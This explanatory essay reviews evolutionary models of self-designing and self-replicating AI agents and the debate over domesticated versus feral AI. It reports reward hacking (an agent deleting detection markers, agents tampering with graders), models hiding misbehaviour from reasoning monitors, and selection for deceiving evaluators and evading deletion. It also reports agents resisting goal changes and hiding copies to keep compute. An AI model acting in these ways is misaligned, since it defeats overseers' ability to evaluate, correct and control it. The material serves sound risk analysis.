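A large population can cross a fitness valley even if most of its members never enter it. A few individuals acquire the first mutation, and one of their descendants acquires the second before the line dies out. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* calls this stochastic tunnelling. It can be extremely slow. An example is a population of, again, a million individuals in which each mutation has a probability of one in a billion, the first lowers fitness by 5%,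 and the pair raises it by 5%.

- The first mutation arises about once every 1,000 generations.
- Its line produces about 20 individuals in total ($1/0.05$) before it dies out.
- The chance that one of the 20 acquires the second mutation is 20 in a billion.
- One in ten of the resulting double mutants establishes.

The average wait is 500 billion generations, or 50 million times as long as for a single mutation with the same benefit.

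A strain of *E. coli* in a long-running laboratory experiment evolved the ability to feed on citrate, at first in a rudimentary form. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* estimates that this form would have lowered fitness between about generations 10,000 and 20,000. Selection would have removed any bacteria that had it before further mutations could make it useful.

Programmers routinely cross such valleys. Someone reorganising a program may break it for several days before producing a better one, while users continue with the old version. An agent can do the same in a private copy, where the broken version doesn't have to compete with anything. This works only if the rule for keeping versions allows temporary declines. A search that accepts only immediate improvements stops at the first peak, whereas one with an archive, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also build on versions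 that scored worse.

Accepting losses helps only if the agent can roughly predict where the next peak lies. A thousand possible edits form 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair on 60 tasks would take about 30 million attempts. An agent that understands the program can rule out most of those pairs without testing them, but it can also misjudge and spend weeks on a redesign that never recovers the initial loss.

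### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao model part of this comparison mathematically and illustrate the model with simulations, not data from real agents. Each individual in the model chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$. In every generation, $a$ succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise $b$ succeeds. Individuals that chose the successful action each leave $k$ offspring, and the others leave none.

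For example, the individuals could be copies of an agent, each renting a server from one of two companies. Every month, one company finds and deletes all the agents on its machines, and the agents at the other company multiply.

If a fraction $f$ of a lineage chooses $a$, the lineage grows by a factor of $kf$ when $a$ succeeds and $k(1-f)$ when $b$ does. Growth factors multiply from one generation to the next, so the long-run outcome depends on the average of their logarithms:

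$$I(f)=\ln k+p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is largest when $f=p$. If the first company is safe 60% of the time, the lineage does best with 60% of its members there. With all its members there, the lineage would grow faster in most months but go extinct in the first month when that company is not safe.

The growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently is its growth regret:

$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

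This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is also the growth rate a gambler loses by betting according to the wrong probabilities. With $p=0.6$ and $f=0.4$, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage's growth factor per generation is about 8% below its maximum. When $f$ is close to $p$, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap cuts the regret to about a quarter.

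### Three ways to adapt

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes permanently, with $p$ going from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the behavior that is best in the new environment. Everyone else still has $f=0.4$. How long does the population take to recover its lost growth?

Under the Darwinian mechanism, individuals cannot change what they inherited, so the adapted lineage has to displace the rest. The natural logarithm of the ratio of its size to theirs grows by an average of 0.081 per generation, which is exactly the regret of the old behaviour. A lineage that starts as one in 10,000 takes about 114 generations to reach half the population, and a rarer one takes longer. If no individual starts with the new behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

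Under the Lamarckian mechanism, the other lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction $\lambda$ of its remaining gap and passes on the result, as the farmers did in Boyd and Richerson's model of guided variation. With $\lambda=0.1$, the gap shrinks by 10% per generation even if nobody started with the right behaviour.

Under the agent-directed mechanism, the agent first generates $n$ variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, anywhere between none and a fraction $\rho$, with all values equally likely. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before. If $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, one generation multiplies the gap by

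$$(1-\lambda)(1-\rho U^*)$$

The table gives the number of generations until only a given share of the initial regret remains, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$.

| Mechanism | 10% left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
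| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The largest gain from the agent-directed mechanism comes with the first variant, when the evaluator has nothing to choose between. This gain therefore depends on the assumption that every variant moves towards the best behaviour. If a variant were equally likely to move away from it, by up to the same fraction of the gap, a single variant would reduce the Lamarckian time of 22 generations only to about 17, and a choice between two would reduce it to about 8. Search would still help, but its benefit would depend on the evaluator.

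### When the ranking holds

Lo and Zhao prove that the three mechanisms rank in this order in the long run if

$$\lambda>1-e^{-\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. The condition says that learning must close the gap faster than selection would. In the example, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.078, and it is 0.1. Agent-directed adaptation is faster than Lamarckian adaptation for any value of $\lambda$, so the condition matters only for the comparison between Lamarckian and Darwinian adaptation.

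A population that learns slowly can adapt more slowly than one that doesn't learn at all. With $\lambda=0.01$, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to remove 99% of its regret, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. The learners improve enough to reduce the adapted lineage's advantage, so it displaces them more slowly, but they take a long time to reach the best behaviour themselves. The same could happen to agents that each improve a little from experience while a much better version exists elsewhere.

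### How much search is worth

The gain from extra variants depends on $\rho$, the largest share of the gap that a single attempt can close. Lo and Zhao use it as their measure of a problem's difficulty, with small values for hard problems. Search adds $2G_n(\rho)$ to the long-run rate at which regret declines, where

$$G_n(\rho)=\mathrm{E}[-\ln(1-\rho U^*)]$$

In the easiest case, $\rho=1$, one attempt can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, and

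$$G_n(1)=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

This sum has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Ten variants give 2.9 and 10,000 give 9.8, so a thousand times as many variants give a little over three times the gain. On harder problems the gain has an upper limit of $-\ln(1-\rho)$, which is 0.69 when $\rho=0.5$. One variant gives 0.31 and ten give 0.61, so further variants add little.

If an agent's only goal is speed and it can test its variants in parallel, it would still generate as many as it could. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which reported running about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

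An agent that also counts the resources it uses would stop adding variants earlier. Suppose that each generation uses one unit of resources and each variant adds 0.05. With $\lambda=0.1$, the number of variants that minimizes total resource use is nine when $\rho=1$, five when $\rho=0.5$ and three when $\rho=0.2$. At $\rho=0.005$ it is zero, because an attempt closes at most half a percent of the gap, which is too little to justify the resources it uses. If the agent learns faster by itself ($\lambda=0.6$), the first three numbers fall to seven, two and one. These numbers also give the fastest adaptation per hour if the agent must test its variants one after another and each lengthens the generation in proportion to the resources it uses.

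The speeds in the table are per generation. A generation of agents might take minutes if it only edits notes, or weeks if it trains a new model. Learning ability, the reach of each attempt and the number of variants stay the same throughout. Real agents would adapt faster if they became better at improving themselves, and more slowly once they had used up the easy improvements.

### Adapting to the wrong target

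The results so far assume that the evaluator correctly identifies the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also prove what happens when search and learning aim at a different value, $\tilde p$. The lineage approaches $\tilde p$ exactly as fast as it would have approached the right value, and more variants speed this up. It improves steadily by its evaluator's measure, but its real regret settles at $R_p(\tilde p)$ rather than falling to zero.

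The effect of a wrong target depends on how far it is from the best value. If the best value is 0.6 and the target is 0.55, the lineage's regret falls from 0.081 to 0.005, a large improvement. If the target is 0.8, its regret rises to 0.105, so it ends up worse than if it had never changed. As the lineage moves from 0.4 to 0.8 it passes 0.6, so its real performance improves and then declines while its measured score keeps rising. Early checks against the real world would therefore show improvement.

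Lo and Zhao mention a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine project. Researchers used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent had made up its use of a tool. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, without solving the problem.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the small lineage with the right behaviour still leaves more offspring than the rest. The closer the wrong target is to the right one, the longer this takes. With a target of 0.55, a lineage that starts as one in 10,000 needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with 114 if the others had never adapted. The correction also requires that some individuals keep the right behaviour, so it cannot happen if every running copy has received the same mistaken update.

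## Whether fitness rises when AIs design their successors

A program that designs its own successor may produce one very unlike itself, which then designs the next program in its own way. In April 2026 Harris, a researcher at University College London, published a model of a population of such programs in which fitness need not rise and can fall to zero.

### From a mutation balance to a one-way tree

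Harris starts from a standard biological model with a finite list of genotypes, each with a fixed fitness and fixed probabilities of mutating into the others. In an example with two genotypes, one has fitness 2, the other has fitness 1, and 10% of each one's offspring are of the other type. Whatever its starting mix, the population settles at 82% of the fitter type, where gains from selection equal losses to mutation. If it starts with only the fitter type, mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.82. Fitness can therefore fall in organisms too, but in this model it stops at a stable level because the same two genotypes keep recurring.

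For self-designing AIs, Harris replaces the list with an infinite tree of programs. Each program has some probability of designing each of the programs on the branches above it, and no path leads back down. The number of different programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage is very unlikely to arrive at the same design twice. Every generation consists of new points on the tree, and there is no fixed mix of types for the population to settle into. (An unchanged copy counts as a new point with the same fitness, so the model can still include copying.)

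People can choose which designs to run, but not what a program designs. Fitness in the model is therefore the amount of computing power people allocate to a program's descendants. They might base this allocation on how well the program does an assigned job, or on their own impression of the program. A program that often crashes before finishing a successor has lower fitness for that reason alone.

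The assumptions so far don't make fitness rise. In the simplest case where it falls, the tree has a single path and each program designs one successor with 90% of its own fitness. After 50 generations, fitness is at 0.5% of its starting value, and it keeps falling towards zero. Selection cannot help, because all the programs in a generation are the same. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is always negative. Adding branches helps only if some of them do better.

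### Lineage exponents

To find out which lineages last, Harris follows the descendants of a single program $n$. Write $\langle f(t)\rangle_n$ for their average fitness $t$ generations later. Each generation multiplies the size of the lineage by that average, so after $s$ generations one unit of the program has become

$$Z_n(s)=\langle f(0)\rangle_n\times\langle f(1)\rangle_n\times\dots\times\langle f(s-1)\rangle_n$$

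The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation in the long run:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

A lineage's long-run growth rate is the geometric mean of its average fitness over time, because growth factors multiply. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 grows as fast as one that stays at 2. If one lineage has a higher long-run growth rate than the rest of the population, it eventually takes over.

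Harris illustrates this with a tree in which each program is equally likely to design either of two successors, one better than itself and one worse. Fitness starts at 1 and changes by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, so it always stays between 0 and 2.

| Steps from the start | Fitness | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Better | 1.5 | 2 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 1 |
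| Better, better | 1.75 | 2 |
| Better, worse | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Worse, better | 0.75 | 1 |
| Worse, worse | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In this tree, a program's exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. The starting program has an exponent of 2 even though half its successors are worse. Some lines of descent begin with a long run of improvements. After ten improvements in a row, no later steps can bring fitness below 1.998, and these lines come to dominate the average.

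The two lineages that split at the first step each start with half the population. The one that began with the better step grows to 75% in the next generation, then 90%, then 96%. The same process repeats within that lineage, more slowly each time because the exponents are closer together. A program that takes one worse step after nine better ones has a fitness of 1.997, almost twice that of the starting program, but its exponent is 1.998 and its lineage dies out. Only the lineages of programs that have never taken a worse step keep the exponent of 2.

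A child program's exponent can equal its parent's or be lower, but it cannot be higher, because the parent's lineage includes the child's. Harris calls the result winnowing. In each generation some branches lose the highest exponent, and all their descendants eventually become a negligible share of the population.

Choosing programs by present fitness works within any one generation of this tree, because the fitter program also has the higher exponent, but it can fail in other trees. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.2. A's lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing, but B's grows by 20% in every generation after the first and overtakes A's in the eighth.

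The same problem arises in practice with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picked parents largely by their own benchmark scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that an agent's score does not match its potential for producing better agents, so they judge each agent by the combined scores of its descendants. This measure resembles a lineage exponent, but it can use only the descendants that exist so far, while the exponent depends on the lineage's unlimited future.

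Even in theory, two lineages can have the same exponent but very different sizes. If one has constant fitness 1 and another has fitness $t/(t+1)$ in generation $t$, both have an exponent of 1, but after 1,000 generations the second is about a thousandth the size of the first. An exponent may also not exist. Harris describes a path where fitness switches between 1 and 2 in blocks that grow so fast (4, 16, 256, then 65,536 generations) that each outweighs all the earlier ones combined. The long-run average then swings between 1 and 2 forever, so Harris has to use its upper and lower limits.

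### What copying adds

Copying lets a lineage keep the fitness it has already reached. Harris considers two versions of this idea, and only the stronger one makes fitness converge.

In the weaker version, every program has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of leaving a successor at least as fit as itself. An exact copy would do. Let $f^*$ be the upper limit of the fitness that the starting program's descendants can reach. Harris proves that the geometric mean of the population's fitness then has a long-run floor of

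$$\eta f^*$$

The formula has the same form as $\sigma Q$ in Eigen's model, the master's reproductive advantage multiplied by the share of its copies that are perfect. Redesign removes offspring from the line of copies just as copying errors do, even when every copy is exact. If a program has fitness 2 and 10% of its offspring are copies while the rest are redesigns, the line of copies shrinks to a fifth of its size each generation.

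Mean fitness can also keep fluctuating above and below that floor. In Harris's counterexample, a main line of programs has fitness 1 for ever. With $\eta$ at one half, half of each program's offspring continue the main line and the other half start a side branch. Branches that start in even generations have fitness 0. Those that start in odd generations have a fitness that one can set at 0.5, and half of their offspring keep it in each later generation while the others drop to 0. Every program meets the condition, but Harris's formulas put mean fitness at 0.4 and 0.625 in alternate generations, without end. (Only relative fitness affects shares of the population, so values below 1 do not imply extinction here.)

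The stronger version requires every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever clones itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit, $f^*$.

The proof compares two groups. Choose a level $a$ that is below $f^*$ but above $(1-\eta)f^*$. The first group contains all locked copies with fitness above $a$, and the second contains everything else. A program in the second group may have fitness of $a$ or less, in which case it cannot make that group grow by more than a factor of $a$. Or it may be an unlocked program with higher fitness, but then at least a share $\eta$ of its offspring are locked copies that join the first group. It contributes at most

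$$(1-\eta)f^*<a$$

to its own group. The second group therefore never grows by more than a factor of $a$ per generation. The first group contains at least one line of clones with fitness above $a$, and no clone ever leaves it, so it takes over. Because the argument works for any $a$ just below $f^*$, mean fitness must approach $f^*$ itself.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. With $f^*=2$, $\eta=0.1$ and $a=1.9$, a line of clones with fitness 1.95 grows at least 2.6% per generation relative to the second group. If it starts at one millionth of that group's size, it may need about 530 generations to match it, or 44 years if each generation takes a month.

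No single program has to reach the limit. If the $k$-th program on a path has fitness $k/(k+1)$, fitness approaches 1 without reaching it, and later locked copies keep displacing earlier ones. Locked copies as a group still always take over, so in the long run nearly every running program no longer designs anything, even though designers produced all the improvements.

An exact copy inherits its parent's way of redesigning offspring along with everything else, so exact copying alone guarantees only the weaker condition. A copy is locked only if someone also switches off its self-modification. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to this, since stored agents don't change. But they don't multiply by cloning, and any agent the program picks as a parent produces a modified agent.

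### When fitness has no upper limit

If reachable fitness has no limit, locking still makes mean fitness exceed any given level at some point, but most of the population may be useless. Harris describes a line of programs whose fitness rises so steeply that each new one outweighs every locked copy made before it. If 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 1% continue the line and 89% have no fitness at all, then close to 89% of the population in every generation are failures, while the few successes drive mean fitness to infinity. Whether the mean can keep returning to low levels is an open question.

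A finite number of computers limits how many copies a program can leave, so the bounded case seems more realistic in the very long run. But over any period that people care about, fast-growing computing power might make fitness behave as if it had no limit.

With bounded fitness and locking, Harris shows that the average benefit to people settles at the benefit expected from a program of fitness $f^*$, provided that no program can do unlimited harm. Convergence doesn't protect people if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because a population of a million programs that is 99.99% good still contains a hundred bad ones.

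### Selection for deception

People who judge programs by their own impressions can be fooled. Harris therefore splits fitness into two parts, one that a program earns through real capability and one that it earns by deceiving its evaluators:

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

He assumes that the two parts vary independently, so that a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum. The total is highest only when both parts are at their maximum, so selection maximises both capability and deception.

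If capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2, the population's fitness ends up at 12. A fully capable and fully honest program has a fitness of 10, so an equally capable rival that also deceives as well as possible grows 20% faster per generation. Starting as one in 10,000 programs, the rival would reach half the population in about 50 generations. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as evaluators allocate more computing power to programs that impress them.

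The result depends on deception and capability being independent. If deception used effort that would otherwise improve capability, and each unit of fitness gained by deceiving meant losing more than one unit from capability, honest programs would have the highest total fitness. Evaluators could try to create these conditions by making deception difficult or disadvantageous.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests. Programs might still exploit flaws in a test, but selection would no longer favour skill at deceiving people in particular. The benefit is narrow because agents already try to defeat automated tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a capability evaluation at OpenAI that year in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This behaviour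 arose within one evaluation, not from selection over generations, but it suggests that selection among lineages would have plenty of such behaviour to act on.

Heavier penalties do not necessarily increase genuine compliance. In Lo and Zhao's model of human control, genuine compliance wins only within a middle range of penalties. Weak penalties leave selfish behaviour advantageous, while very strong ones increase the advantage of faking compliance or evading control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

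### Which assumptions fail outside human control

Human control of computing power is central to Harris's interpretation of the model, but his proof does not use it. The theorem requires each program to have a fixed fitness, regardless of who or what sets it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. In an ecosystem, a program's fitness would be its success at getting and keeping machines, so convergence to maximum fitness would harm the machines' owners.

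Control can also fade gradually. In Lo and Zhao's model, failures sometimes hit all copies of a lineage at once, and people restore the copies that helped them. Helpfulness can therefore be an advantage overall, even though it slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But if failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, the advantage disappears once a lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's ability to restore it. This happens even if people always recognise which copies helped them.

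Harris also assumes that programs do not communicate. In his tree of programs, each has one parent, which rules out merged models and borrowed code. His growth formula works for a lineage because nothing enters it from outside. It fails for a trait that other lineages can acquire, such as a useful note that agents pass around, because the trait can spread even if its first carriers don't leave more descendants. Agents do share findings when they can. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem did this. An update sent to every machine could also overwrite the locked copies that the theorem depends on.

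In the model, a program's designs depend only on the program itself, but real agents could examine their rivals before designing a successor. One might design a successor that deletes competing copies or, like the parasites in Tierra, uses their code. The fitness of a locked copy would then depend on which other programs were present, so it could be high in one generation and zero in a later one.

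The most important assumption is that a copy keeps its fitness. People running a closed experiment can nearly guarantee this by never changing the test, but copies on the open internet have no such guarantee. Consider a locked copy that starts with a fitness of 2 and loses 1% of its current fitness in every generation, as defenders learn to recognise it and companies close the security holes it uses. Its lineage grows for about 69 generations, until its fitness drops below 1. It then shrinks, returning to its original size after about 139 generations and continuing towards nothing. Its lineage exponent is zero. A lineage that keeps redesigning itself and holds its fitness at 1.1 would outlast it, despite starting with little more than half its fitness.

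A sudden change would be worse for the locked copy. One generation with zero fitness ends a lineage, however well it did before, and a single new defence could stop every member of a lineage of identical copies from replicating.

The model also omits chance. Harris treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a share $\eta$ of each program's offspring is always locked. But a newly designed program would start on one machine. If it leaves two offspring and each has a 10% chance of being a locked copy, there is an 81% chance that neither is locked, and the best design in the population could disappear in its first generation. A developer can prevent that by saving every version, but a population outside human control would have to save its own versions.

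## Whether such AI populations would evolve by natural selection

In Harris's model, the lineages that leave the most copies take over, whether people or the environment determine which programs get computers. The traits of those lineages depend on which of the two does the selecting. Dogs and wolves share an ancestor and both evolved by selection, but people chose which dogs could breed. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents would evolve more like dogs or more like wolves.

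### Hendrycks's argument

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin summed up the conditions for natural selection as variation, unequal reproduction and heredity. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three because many systems will exist, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy the features of the successful ones.

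His second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He imagines companies with different rules for their agents, where one agent must never break the law and another only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will generally outperform the first, and companies that refuse to use such agents will lose to those that do. After months or years without needing to correct an agent, companies will stop checking its work. Eventually AIs will develop the next AIs, and people will lose influence over what those new AIs are like. A few careful developers cannot prevent this, because other developers' agents will outcompete theirs.

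However, having more options does not always make an agent more successful. If an agent gains 5 units from an undetected offence and loses 100 from a detected one, offending benefits it on average only when the chance of detection is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. An agent that could reliably recognise safe opportunities would still do better than a law-abiding rival, as Hendrycks expects, but one that misjudged them would do worse.

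Natural selection can also favour helping others, especially relatives. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, it favours an act of help when

$$rb>c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full siblings $r$ is one half. For exact copies it is 1, so an agent could evolve to give up two offspring whenever a fellow copy gained three. Hendrycks doubts that the conditions for altruism would hold between advanced AIs and people, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to think otherwise. The members of a lineage could cooperate fully with one another and still be selfish towards everyone else.

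### More and less Darwinian populations

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

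In 2009, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian ones. Typical cases, such as wild animals, score highly on most dimensions. Marginal cases score highly on fewer of them. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses reproduce but have no source of variation.

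The first five rows of the table are features from Godfrey-Smith's scheme. Boudry and Friederich also compare populations on the last two.

| Feature | Typical Darwinian population | Agents that copy their files exactly and redesign themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Perfect, so copying adds no variation |
| Supply of variation | Plentiful, mostly small changes | Whatever the agents try, including complete redesigns |
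| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so small changes have small effects | Uneven, since one wrong character can break a program |
| Reason for success | Mostly the individual's own features | Its own features, but also the machine it runs on and luck in sampling |
| Separate reproductive cells | Yes, in most animals | No clear equivalent, since copies can inherit notes from a parent's working life |
| Route of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Also between unrelated agents, through shared notes and code |
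| Direction of change | None | Planned |

Exact copying by itself would make a population of agents only marginally Darwinian, like a population of computer viruses. Directed variation makes the population more Darwinian in one respect, because it adds the missing differences between agents, but less so in another, because those differences are designed. Boudry and Friederich leave open whether copying errors or deliberate changes would be the main source of variation in AIs. Because checksums remove nearly all copying errors, the main source would almost certainly be deliberate changes and their unintended side effects.

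A population's position on such a scale does not determine which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich address that question through domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so today's systems are domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could select AIs for lethality. If agents began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

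Boudry and Friederich also doubt that commercial competition amounts to blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish accidents. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. In terms of the arithmetic above, detection was likely and the penalty was high. They admit that regulators may find AI harder to manage than aircraft, because it has many more uses and even its designers do not fully understand how it works.

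### The exchange in PNAS

The debate resumed in April 2026, when Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI, but they think the ecosystem scenario is much nearer. They warn of a possible "major transition" in evolution. There have been only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

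HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* predicts that AI will evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. The article also treats adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material. By using these, an agent could gain a tested ability in one step, much as a bacterium can take up a whole gene.

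Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Selecting cattle for milk and sheep for wool did not make the animals harder to control, but developers select AIs for intelligence, which might. A replicator can also be dangerous without intelligence, like the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

They also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders delete 99.9% of ordinary agents but only 90% of an evasive kind that makes up one in 10,000 agents. Each round of deletion multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary agents by 100. If the survivors then multiply equally fast, evasive agents make up 1% of the population after one round, half after two and 99% after three. If every agent is an exact copy of an ordinary one, there is no evasive kind to select, and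 the population evolves resistance only if some agents change themselves.

Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* disputed how close this danger is. He condensed it into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replied that the system is a case of breeding, because its designers chose the benchmarks that decided which agents reproduced. He also pointed out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with a command line can copy files.

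Control over AI is also spread among many people. A company may select a model for docility, and then social media platforms may select versions that hold users' attention while criminals select versions that evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops with different preferences, and argues that such variety makes one selfish type less likely to emerge everywhere. His argument works for traits on which the selectors disagree, but it is weaker for traits that many of them want, such as the ability to work without supervision.

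Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, by accident or through malice, and would be hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

Müller and colleagues replied in July that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. They also cited the recent experiments on self-copying and argued that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training.

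In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by visible traits, without understanding the genetics. He accepts that this carries some risk. On deception, he argues that a moth's misleading wing pattern serves its genes because moths with better patterns leave more offspring, whereas a language model's future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. That may often be true of a single conversation, but it stops being true if people give more computing power to the systems that impress them, as Harris assumes. Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

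Eight days after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators could not enforce a distinction that nobody had made measurable. They proposed assessing five properties of any system of agents:

- whether it can start new copies by itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist
- whether it has ways to produce such changes
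- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity or survival favour some versions
- whether it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented servers

Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run, has been cited as a sign of urgency. Such an agent has variation and persistence, but natural selection also requires a population that reproduces.

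Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merges. They would also set conditions for release, such as no unsupervised deployment by the agent and a way to revoke each variant. Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules. One possible numerical threshold is a mean fitness of 1 without human help, the minimum for a population to sustain itself.

### Who makes the changes and who controls reproduction

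The claim that planning makes evolution less Darwinian combines two independent questions: whether changes arise at random or by design, and whether anyone controls which individuals reproduce.

| | People control reproduction | Nobody controls the whole population's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | Traditional dog breeding | Wild bacteria, Tierra |
| Planned changes | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Escaped agents that redesign themselves |

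The protection that Boudry and Friederich describe comes from human control of reproduction. They consider guided selection more important than directed variation. Escaped agents would therefore lose that protection even if they planned every change. Conversely, an agent can improve itself without reproducing. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* says that recursive self-improvement "could cause problems" but "is not replication".

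Planning does not necessarily weaken selection, because the selection term of the Price equation is the same whether the variation arose by accident or design. If every lineage improves by the same amount, the differences between them remain, so selection continues much as before.

Planning does weaken selection if it makes lineages more alike. When Boyd and Richerson's farmers all close a fraction $a$ of the gap to the best planting date, each generation multiplies the difference between any two lineages by $1-a$, and the variance by

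$$(1-a)^2$$

When $a$ is one fifth, the variance falls to 64% of its original value after one generation and to 11% after five. This happens only if all lineages have the same target date. If each lineage has its own target, the lineages end up differing as much as their targets do, and selection then favours the lineages whose targets lead to the most copies.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent AIs would submit to a blind process instead of directing their own evolution. But each agent can plan only its own descendants unless it also controls its rivals. If 1% of a population prioritizes growth and grows by 10% per generation, while the rest grow by 5%, the fast growers will make up half the population after about 99 generations. This can happen even if every agent planned every change to itself and none planned the overall outcome. Agents could prevent it by agreeing on limits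 and enforcing them, or one group could domesticate the others by controlling which of them reproduce.

### Agents that refuse to change their goals

If selection acts on the goals of lineages, it matters whether those goals can change. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI would usually protect its goals, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. For example, an agent that wants to prove theorems would accept an edit that improved its memory, because that would help it prove more of them, but it would refuse an edit that made it want money instead, because its successor would prove fewer.

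If an AI lineage copied its goals exactly, it could keep them indefinitely while its skills improved. The transmission term of the Price equation would be zero for goals, and selection could act only between lineages whose goals already differed. For example, if lineages differ in how much they value having descendants, from 0 to 6 on some scale, selection can raise the average to 6 but no further, whereas in organisms mutation would eventually produce a 7. If all the agents descend from one model with one set of goals, selection cannot act on goals.

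This would prevent the gradual build-up of selfishness that Boudry and Friederich say a truly Darwinian scenario requires, but agents could still behave selfishly. An agent whose only goal is to prove theorems still needs computers, and it might copy itself and hide the copies to keep its access to those computers. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, does not involve natural selection. Boudry finds it weak and speculative.

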